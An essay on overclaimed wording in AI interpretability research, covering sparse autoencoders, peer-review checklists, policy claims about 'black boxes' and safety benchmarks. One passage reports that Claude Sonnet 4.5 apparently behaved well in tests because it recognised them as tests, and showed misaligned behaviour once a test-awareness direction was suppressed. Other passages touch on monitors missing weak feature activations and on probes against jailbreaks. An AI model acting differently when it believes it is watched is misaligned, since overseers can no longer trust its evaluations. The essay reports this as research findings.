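Casper thought interpretability researchers were partly to blame. He published *EIS XIII* in May 2024, on the day Anthropic released a paper about sparse autoencoders in one of its large models. He praised the paper's experiments but accused Anthropic of overselling its interpretability work, and wrote that this "seems to have led to" the 2023 claim in the policy document.

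Earlier that month he had listed ten things the paper might do and given each a probability. By his count it did three. It gave proofs of concept for useful tasks, for example, but did not show that sparse autoencoders were better than other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour. He then scored the paper. It gained 1 − p for each thing it did and lost p for each thing it did not do, where p was his probability. The total is therefore the number of things done minus the sum of the probabilities:

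$$3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

Casper had expected the paper to do between three and four of the ten, and it did three. His worry about publicity rests much more on the paper's wording than on this small shortfall. He objected, for example, to the sentence "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". A reader could take this to mean that researchers can now interpret large models, but an autoencoder can produce many interpretable features and still miss most of what a model does.

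Another commenter illustrated the difference with a feature that represented the idea of an AI system becoming uncontrollable and threatening humanity. Some text that was clearly about this idea, including the words "Destroy all technology other than their own", activated the feature only weakly. A monitor that responded only to strong activations would miss such text. The commenter chose the example by hand, so it does not show how often this happens.

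Several people rejected Casper's account of the policy document. One pointed out that Anthropic's team had clearly said the problem was far from solved. Chris Olah had told the *New York Times* that there were "lots of other challenges ahead", and the researchers wrote in the paper that they were unsure whether their methods measured what they really cared about. Another concluded that Andreessen Horowitz was lying to governments and had not been misled by hype.

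Casper called these points "basically fair". He agreed that Olah's team had described the remaining work well, but still thought the misconception must have come from somewhere and that sentences like the one about large models contributed to it. Someone else suggested that researchers write defensively to make their statements harder to misuse, but admitted that it might not be worth the effort.

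The dates weaken both sides' evidence. The sentence about large models appeared six months after the letter, so it cannot have caused the claim. Olah's remark and the paper's admission are from the same month, so they cannot show what the firm's staff had read in 2023. Neither can Olah's later essay, "The Next Five Hurdles", in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Anthropic's publicity from October 2023 is early enough to have influenced the claim. Casper writes that the company's announcements always combine talk of groundbreaking progress with a reminder that interpretability is not yet solved. Someone who remembered only the talk of progress might have written the firm's sentence.

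Any link between the firm's claim and loose wording in research papers is an inference, supported mainly by the timing. The firm did not name any research, company or method in the sentence, or use the words "mechanistic" or "faithful", and nobody there has explained where the claim came from.

"Explainable", which Casado put in quotation marks, is a more likely source of confusion. An attention map or a chain of thought gives a plausible explanation of almost any answer, so in a loose sense engineers could already "explain" a model's conclusions. Casado's argument needed faithful explanations, because a convincing but false account of a model would not ensure safety. But when challenged, Casado did not defend himself by appealing to the loose sense, and Nanda had ruled out an innocent misreading.

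### "Prove" in the dispute over a California bill

In 2024 the firm made a second such claim, about verification, while campaigning against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models. According to *Lies and deception*, the firm said the bill would require developers "to prove that their models can't possibly be used" for certain dangerous purposes.

A requirement for mathematical proof would have amounted to a ban, because no developer could meet it for a large language model. The bill required "reasonable assurance", which its text at the time said did not mean full or even practical certainty. Legislators later replaced "assurance" with "care", an even weaker standard. The firm, which had presented the black box problem as solved when arguing that regulation was unnecessary, argued that the bill was impossible to obey by treating its legal standard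 as a demand for mathematical proof.

### Wording in 2025 and 2026

Andreessen Horowitz has since signed a more careful letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), which also defends open models. In a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the letter argues that openness allows many people to "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards". Researchers can do all of this without understanding how a model reaches its answers. "Open weights" is also a more accurate term than "open-source code", because people need the weights to study a model.

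Interpretability researchers have told the US government the opposite of what the firm said in 2023. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a 2025 submission on the national AI Action Plan, states that "AI systems are black boxes" and that this prevents people from building many ambitious applications. The researchers have an interest in saying so because they work on the problem, but people who sell the systems describe them similarly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about how researchers began to open the black box, but he also acknowledged in 2025 that they do not yet understand current models.

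The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 with Bengio as chair, keeps this qualification. It states that developers still understand little about how their general-purpose models work and that interpretability research is at an early stage.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is less careful about guarantees than the Singapore Consensus, which presented them as a research aim. The code's examples of measures that companies can take to make models safer include filtering training data and blocking harmful outputs, which companies already do, and techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. The verification results described earlier cover much smaller networks, specially designed ones or very narrow properties, and none comes close to a guarantee about how a leading language model behaves in general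 use. A reader without technical training could easily assume from the code that all the measures it lists are available.

The code also mentions unfaithful chains of thought as a possible result of bad training data. It does not specify a test for them, so two companies could examine the same texts and report very different rates of unfaithfulness, as happened with Young's classifiers.

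## What reviewers are asked to check

Most research papers go through peer review, in which other researchers read a submission and advise whether to publish it. Two of the venues where interpretability researchers publish, NeurIPS and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), ask reviewers to compare claims with evidence. Of the two, only the ACL gives reviewers a general instruction to look for undefined terms, and neither automatically rejects a paper for overclaiming.

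### The rules at NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review

The machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. The first question in its *Paper Checklist* (2026) is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". Claims should match the results and how far those results are likely to generalise. NeurIPS (2025) requires authors to include the completed checklist in the final version of an accepted paper.

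Authors can answer "no" to a question. In 2025 NeurIPS told reviewers that a "no" is "typically not grounds for rejection" and that they should generally reward authors for being open about limitations. The 2026 guidelines for NeurIPS's Evaluations & Datasets track repeat both points. This policy makes honest answers safer, but it also gives authors less reason to fix a problem they have admitted.

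The main NeurIPS reviewing guidelines (2026) tell reviewers to consider whether claims are well supported. Highly novel papers may describe ideas too large to test in one paper, but they still have to support their claims strongly. NeurIPS contrasts this with workshops, where ideas may be only partly supported. The guidelines don't generally ask authors to define their terms. They say applied papers should explain jargon from the field of application, but this doesn't cover machine learning terms such as "mechanistic" and "faithful".

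ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the ACL's conferences, is more specific. It gives reviewers a list of common faults, with codes they can cite:

- G4: key terms are vague, and the authors neither define them nor cite a definition.
- M5: the authors have not clearly stated all their assumptions.
- R2: the claim covers more than the sample. For example, the authors tested language models of one size and wrote about language models in general.
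- R3: the authors present speculation as a conclusion.
- R4: the authors overclaim, for instance by concluding from benchmark scores that models "understand" language.

The same guidelines limit what reviewers can demand. A paper needs only enough evidence to support its claims, so authors accused of overclaiming can weaken a claim instead of running another experiment. Reviewers also don't have to read appendices, so they may miss a caveat that appears only there.

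ACL Rolling Review can reject a paper without a full review if it has no limitations section or if its authors systematically fail to answer the checklist properly. Vague terms and overclaiming are not grounds for this kind of rejection, but reviewers can lower the paper's soundness score for them, which they have to justify in writing. A paper could therefore fail because of its wording, but only if a reviewer notices the problem and considers it serious.

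There is little evidence on whether such checklists change what authors write. ACL Rolling Review reports that some authors answer "yes" to every question, even those that don't apply to their work. Three of the ten papers that Lin and Liu audited in full came from the main NeurIPS conferences of 2023 and 2024, after the checklist began. None had a section on identification assumptions, and two treated a validation score as causal support. But NeurIPS does not ask for such a section in its question about claims, and Lin and Liu did not compare these papers with earlier ones. Joshi and colleagues could not make that comparison either, because they audited only papers from 2021 onwards.

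### Two peer-reviewed accounts of one kind of network

Reviewers may also accept an explanation that later turns out to be incomplete. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same small networks. Both had passed peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

The networks had learned to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of items. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways. Given any two of these shuffles, the network has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

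In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and picks the shuffle whose matrix best fits the product.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the setup and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where each matrix is a single number. They argued that the neurons check where individual cards end up. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place j, and the second moves the card in place k to place 1. Together they move a card from place 5 to place 1 only if j equals k. The values in one of their examples amount to a neuron that adds a number for each shuffle:

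$$(2j - 6) + (6 - 2k) = 2(j - k)$$

The sum is 0 only if the card goes from place 5 to place 1, so a positive output rules that out. ReLU turns negative sums into 0, and a second neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. There are 25 pairs of starting and finishing places, and checking all of them is enough to identify the combined shuffle.

Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions. Reversing the signs of the numbers for one shuffle cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing them for both left it at 100%, as they had predicted. They wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered the networks.

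Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts were incomplete. They tested explanations by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds any other answer's in that network. It also calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer's lead is larger than that limit, the real network must also give the right answer. An explanation that leaves out too much produces a useless guarantee of 0% accuracy.

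Wu's team trained 100 networks on shuffles of five items. The explanation from Stander's team could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them. Wu's team found that its own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to test every pair of shuffles. "Verified" has its strict meaning here, because the program that computes these guarantees never overstates the true accuracy. Wu's team claims to understand only about half of the networks.

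"Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations" repeats the interventions on a network that the account by Stander's team could not fit, and the results went in the same direction. Passing those tests was therefore weak evidence for the account. The paper adds that a guarantee of 0% accuracy is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic.

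ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to look for citations that misstate a source. Lan and colleagues misstate what Wu's team found when they describe the first two accounts as partly correct but "incomparable" because of inconsistent methods. Stander's team had deliberately used the same setup as the first paper, and Wu's team compared the two accounts directly. Each account described a real property of individual neurons, but neither fully explained how the neurons work together. Lin and Liu's description of the paper by Makelov and colleagues has a similar problem.

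A reviewer could have questioned the word "completely", but finding out what was missing took new research.

### Three proposals from 2026

Lin and Liu want NeurIPS and similar conferences to add five requirements to their checklists:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the identification strategy, meaning the method that is supposed to establish the cause.
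3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, why they are plausible and what evidence supports them.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were violated, or state what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what happens to their conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

A paper can meet the fourth requirement with one sentence stating what would count against an assumption. The authors don't have to run an experiment to test the assumption.

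Joshi and colleagues propose a one-page checklist that authors can complete themselves. Authors record what they measured, which rung of the causal ladder their method reaches, and which rung their claim needs. If the claim needs a higher rung than the method reaches, they strengthen the method or weaken the wording. They also list the explanations they have not ruled out, the variations they tried, and the models and tasks to which the result applies.

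Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication. They propose a public website where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and objections to individual graphs or claims. Users would link each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If someone refuted an assumption, the site would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert people following those claims. Users would also debate proposed guidelines, and professional auditors could later adopt the best ones.

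The website has no users yet. Lan and colleagues cite reporting standards in other fields as precedents, including a 2001 standard for experiments that measure gene activity, but give no figures on whether those standards improved papers. They have built a small tool that asks a language model whether a written explanation of a circuit provides evidence on points such as robustness and random seeds. The tool can find missing tests, but it checks only the written explanation, so it could miss a badly run experiment that is described well.

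### Rewriting one claim

Suppose researchers write, "We identify the circuit that encodes deception." They gave a language model 1,000 factual questions and told it to lie on half of them. A probe at layer 12 distinguished the two kinds of prompt with 94% accuracy. When the model was told to lie, switching off four attention heads reduced its rate of false answers from 90% to 60%.

Most of the words in the claim cause problems:

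- "Deception" needs a definition. Here it means giving false answers on request, but a reader might think of a model that misleads its developers on its own initiative.
- "Encodes" rests on the probe, which shows only that the information is decodable. The probe may simply detect the instruction to lie.
- "The" implies that no other circuit does the same job, but the researchers tested only one set of heads.
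- "Circuit" suggests parts that work together. Switching off all four heads at once doesn't show how they interact, or whether all four matter.

The two experiments also don't support each other as much as the sentence suggests, because the researchers never tested whether the heads affect or use the information that the probe reads.

Lin and Liu's requirements would make the researchers state another assumption, that switching off the heads affects lying in particular and not the model's ability to follow instructions. They could test this by telling the model to answer in French. If it often answered in English once the heads were off, the heads would probably matter for following instructions generally. Suppose instead that it obeyed 97% of the time before and 96% after. The researchers could then write:

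> When we told the model to give false answers to factual questions, switching off four attention heads reduced false answers from 90% to 60%. It barely affected whether the model obeyed an instruction to answer in French. Separately, a probe at layer 12 could identify which prompts asked for false answers. We did not test whether the heads use this information, whether other heads have a similar effect, or whether the results hold when nobody asks the model to lie.

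This is much longer, but the title could still be short, such as "Switching off four attention heads reduces lying on request". Without the French test, the researchers could still publish the result if they listed general instruction-following as an explanation they had not ruled out.

Joshi and colleagues' checklist would not catch every problem in the original sentence. Their scoring guide would not let the researchers keep "encodes" based on the probe, but the checklist would.

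### Objections

Reviewers already have too much work. ACL Rolling Review (2026) says it faces a "reviewing crisis", with about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. In response, the ACL announced that from October 2026 it would cap submissions at the number its reviewers could handle. A numbered section on assumptions would give reviewers more to read and take up space in papers limited to four or eight pages.

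Software could do some of the checking. In the audit by Joshi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored all 186 claims for about $14. But the models' ratings of how strongly a claim was worded often differed, and ACL Rolling Review forbids reviewers from giving confidential papers to AI services that may keep and use them. Authors can check their own drafts without breaking that rule, so it makes more sense to use such a tool before submission.

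A checklist can also make weak work look rigorous, since some authors answered "yes" to everything without thinking about it. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish serious answers from perfunctory ones. This would help, but it would add to the reviewers' work. Lan and colleagues say that passing a checklist should be only one part of judging a study.

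Others worry that standards would slow down exploratory research, or that the field is changing too fast for any standard to last. Lan and colleagues reply that general methods such as activation patching are likely to remain in use, and that guidelines should set only minimal requirements. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist is not meant to discourage exploration. The objection is much stronger against rules that demand more experiments than against rules about wording, because a researcher with a preliminary result can write "is decodable from" as quickly as "encodes". The more modest claim may still lower her paper's score, since ACL reviewers also rate how exciting they find a paper.

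Conference rules also don't apply to research that isn't submitted to a conference. Lin and Liu's audit includes two papers on sparse autoencoders that Anthropic published on its own website, and neither stated its identification assumptions. Researchers who do submit their work can post it online first, so readers may see the original wording before reviewers do.

The website that Lan and colleagues propose could cover this work if researchers used it. Some already do similar checking in the comments on LessWrong. One researcher used causal scrubbing to retest the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found for the Mary-and-John task, and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. The result appeared in a comment under a blog post, where readers of Wang's paper could easily miss it.

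## Whether loose wording has changed what is studied and funded

Rewriting a claim can correct one paper, but loose wording would do more lasting damage if it also influenced which research gets done. The hypothesis is that a label such as "mechanistic" draws money, students or citations away from work that meets the label's conditions and toward work that does not.

The hypothesis that loose wording has changed what is studied and funded could be false in more than one way. For example, if 20 of the 25 papers labelled "mechanistic" identify a mechanism in one year, and 30 of 100 do so two years later, the label has become less informative, but the amount of strict work has grown. The extra papers may have been prompted by an impressive result, and might have been written whatever the field was called. Supporting the hypothesis requires evidence that the word itself attracted resources and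 that strict work received less than it otherwise would have.

### Money, students and citations

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue most directly for the hypothesis. They write that students need advisers and funders need grantees, so researchers have good reasons to call their work mechanistic. Charities in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI, have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that incoming PhD students were most excited about this subject. Student societies at many elite universities discuss it over free meals.

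This is weak evidence that the label itself attracted money and students. It shows that they went to research with the label, but not that similar research without it attracted less money or fewer students. The charities wanted to reduce catastrophic risk and might have paid for the same experiments under another name. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect some of the money to disappear if people who work on AI alignment stop believing in the research, which suggests that funders care about what it can achieve.

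The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability has grown quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences. "Mechanistic interpretability" was a keyword of 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, a rise from about 0.1% of all papers to 0.5%. They found no similar topic that shrank as a result. The broader keyword "interpretability" also grew, reaching more than four times its 2022 level.

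These figures are evidence against the idea that the label drew papers away from neighbouring topics. But they cannot show whether strict work suffered, because strict and loose work share the keyword. They also can't distinguish new research from relabelled research. A researcher who trained probes in 2022 and called the work "interpretability" could do the same work in 2025, call it "mechanistic interpretability", and have it counted as growth.

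Citations could show whether the newer community drew attention away from the older one. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, built a citation network of 185,384 papers around two language-processing conferences, but treated interpretability and analysis as one subject. The number of papers on it rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than in any other subject area that had existed since 2020, and most citations to them came from papers on other subjects. So the older community's conferences published more of this work while the newer community grew.

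Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people. Those who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress lower than the others did. A fashionable label could produce this pattern, because outsiders would know the field's reputation better than its results. The pattern could also arise because, as Mosbach and colleagues suggest, outsiders read only the best-known papers, while specialists also read the average ones.

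Sparse autoencoders offer a better test, because they became popular at a known time. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that Anthropic's results of October 2023 inspired a "flurry" of further work. A review by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, covers 138 studies, though that total does not show how many came before and after October 2023. Anthropic's researchers had called their work mechanistic since 2021, but the rush to sparse autoencoders came only after those researchers had published features that people could understand. The results, or the publicity for them, explain the timing better than a word that had been in use for years.

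### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In April 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind mainly aimed to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Within a year the team had made this work a lower priority.

The team had tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of recognising when a user wants something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected harmful and harmless prompts and added jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They trained two kinds of probe on the internal values of a model with 9 billion parameters, one that used the values directly and one that could use only a few of an autoencoder's features.

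They expected the second kind to do better on new jailbreaks. A probe that relies on a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data. The opposite happened:

- The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on 3,850 new examples with unfamiliar jailbreaks. If one picked a harmful and a harmless prompt at random, it would score the harmful one higher more than 99.8% of the time.
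- A probe with a single feature could not even fit the training data.
- A probe with about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new examples.
- Further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

An ordinary probe also performed worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the internal values than on the values themselves, so the autoencoder had lost some relevant information.

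The autoencoder's features also helped the team notice that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected the data, which helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison understates the autoencoder's contribution. Smith and colleagues add that other researchers had found such patterns with simpler methods.

The team did not think this experiment alone justified a change, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The team concluded that autoencoders were still useful for exploration, but speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

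In December 2025 the team went further and gave up full reverse engineering as its main aim. Nanda (2025) explained the new approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes it at length. Researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and choose a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem that they can study in current models. They try the simplest methods first, including some that don't require looking inside the model, such as reading the chain of thought or changing the prompt.

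The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team mentions that subtracting the direction might itself have pushed the model towards bad behaviour, but thinks this is unlikely. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

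The team gives several reasons for the change, and wording is not among them. Newer models behave in ways that are more relevant to safety, and existing techniques work poorly on long chains of thought and on models that act as agents. Progress on reverse engineering had disappointed the team. It also thought that very powerful AI might arrive within two to five years, so it preferred work that would be useful soon. People may not notice how a word influences them, but this account is credible because the team had published its disappointing results months before it announced the new approach.

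The team says it spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reproduce a model's internal values more accurately using few features, without knowing what a better score meant for understanding the model. A vague goal can waste effort like this even if nobody chose it because of its name. The team also considers autoencoders too inaccurate to count as reverse engineering, and says they are about "representations not mechanisms". By this judgment, one of the most popular methods in mechanistic interpretability did not meet the label's original condition.

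A well-known team moved from strict work to looser work because of its results and priorities, not because of loose wording. From the outside, the change looks like what the hypothesis predicts, because the field kept the label.

The label "mechanistic" did not determine other people's research priorities either. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), DeepMind's researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving autoencoders lower priority. A month later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The two companies used the same word and had access to much the same research, but reached different conclusions.

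Strict work has also continued. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply from December 2025, argues that researchers are finding simpler circuits that describe models more faithfully, and that full understanding is still worth pursuing. The DeepMind team says it is hard to tell whether too many or too few people work on reverse engineering. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. With that much growth, strict work could have gained people even if its share of the field shrank.

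### Safety benchmarks and general ability

Researchers have measured a parallel problem with the word "safety". Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model, get higher safety scores, and present ordinary progress as progress on safety.

They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one ability score per model. They then correlated the models' ranking on ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

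| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgment | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
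| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between ordinary tests of ability averaged 67.5%. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with ability. A few correlated negatively, so more capable models scored as less safe.

Calibration shows how a measure's name can mislead. A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are

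$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24 \qquad 0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$$

The second model looks better calibrated only because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

Ren and colleagues also found that later researchers do not always follow careful instructions about measurement. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous questions mostly reflect ability, but Google DeepMind has reported them as a measure of safety. In research on whether image classifiers still work on blurred or noisy pictures, early measures controlled for general ability, but later work stopped using them.

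This is much better evidence than anyone has for "mechanistic", because it compares a label with a number. It does not show that the benchmarks are useless. If more capable models really repeat fewer falsehoods, they have improved in that respect, and a high correlation mainly suggests that the problem may shrink without special effort. Correlations between benchmarks also cannot establish the paper's conclusion that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for research.

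The study also doesn't measure where funding went. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers describe ordinary work as safety research to appeal to grant-makers, and that companies do so for public relations. Both claims are plausible, but Ren and colleagues examined no grant applications, so this part of their argument is no stronger than Saphra and Wiegreffe's.

### What loose labels can do for a field

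Saphra and Wiegreffe complain about the word "mechanistic", but they credit the community that uses it with making interpretability popular. That community's meetings now often include speakers from the older interpretability community. A strict definition of the word would have made it harder to invite them, because someone would have had to decide whose work qualified.

An ambitious name can also attract funding for rigorous work. ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to pursue guarantees for advanced AI, and part of the money now goes to modelling and verification tools that people can use to produce proofs in the full sense. Such names do little harm if readers understand that they describe a goal, but they do harm when a paper uses them to describe its result.

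Overcorrecting is also a danger. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) objected to researchers who understate what language systems can do, often in reaction to hype. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered the passages in a reading test and cut the F1 score of one of the best systems from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems in general. Bowman also looked at ten papers on pretrained language models from a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model released after summer 2019 and five studied only BERT.

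Bowman worried that such claims would make researchers less credible. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe someone who says the system understands nothing, and may then ignore the same person's warning about bias. He did not measure this effect, and he said that hype is harmful too. But his examples show that the remedy for a vague strong claim is an exact claim rather than a weak one. A researcher who changes a model's answer by patching values inside it, but reports only that those values "correlate with" the answer, has also misreported the experiment.

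### How to separate a word from the results it names

An experiment could test whether the word "mechanistic" affects how grant proposals are scored. Researchers could write four versions of a proposal, pairing each of two methods (a probe or an intervention) with each of two labels ("mechanistic interpretability" or "analysis of model internals"), and send each assessor one version at random. If the probe proposal scored higher when it was called "mechanistic interpretability", the wording would have raised the score, since the method was the same. The same design would work with students choosing a project or reviewers reading an abstract.

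Funders' records could be used to test whether wording affects funding. Researchers could remove "verified", "mechanistic" and "faithful" from old applications, including rejected ones, and have experts grade the methods. If applications with equal grades were funded at different rates depending on whether they originally used these words, that would be evidence of an effect, though applicants who use the words may differ in other ways, such as whom they know.

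One could compare citations of papers from the two communities that use the same method in the same year, such as two papers on linear probes. For sparse autoencoders, monthly counts of new projects around the good results of October 2023 and the bad results of March 2025 would show whether researchers respond to such results. If fewer projects started some months after the bad results, researchers were probably following the evidence. If they moved to another method with the same label but no better evidence, the label would be a more likely explanation.

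None of these studies would show whether strict work lost out. That requires a yearly count of papers that identify a mechanism, however they are labelled. This may be easier than measuring exaggeration, because it depends on what each paper's method can show, not on how strongly it is worded. In the pilot by Joshi and colleagues, the scores that language models gave the claims agreed more closely on methods than on wording.
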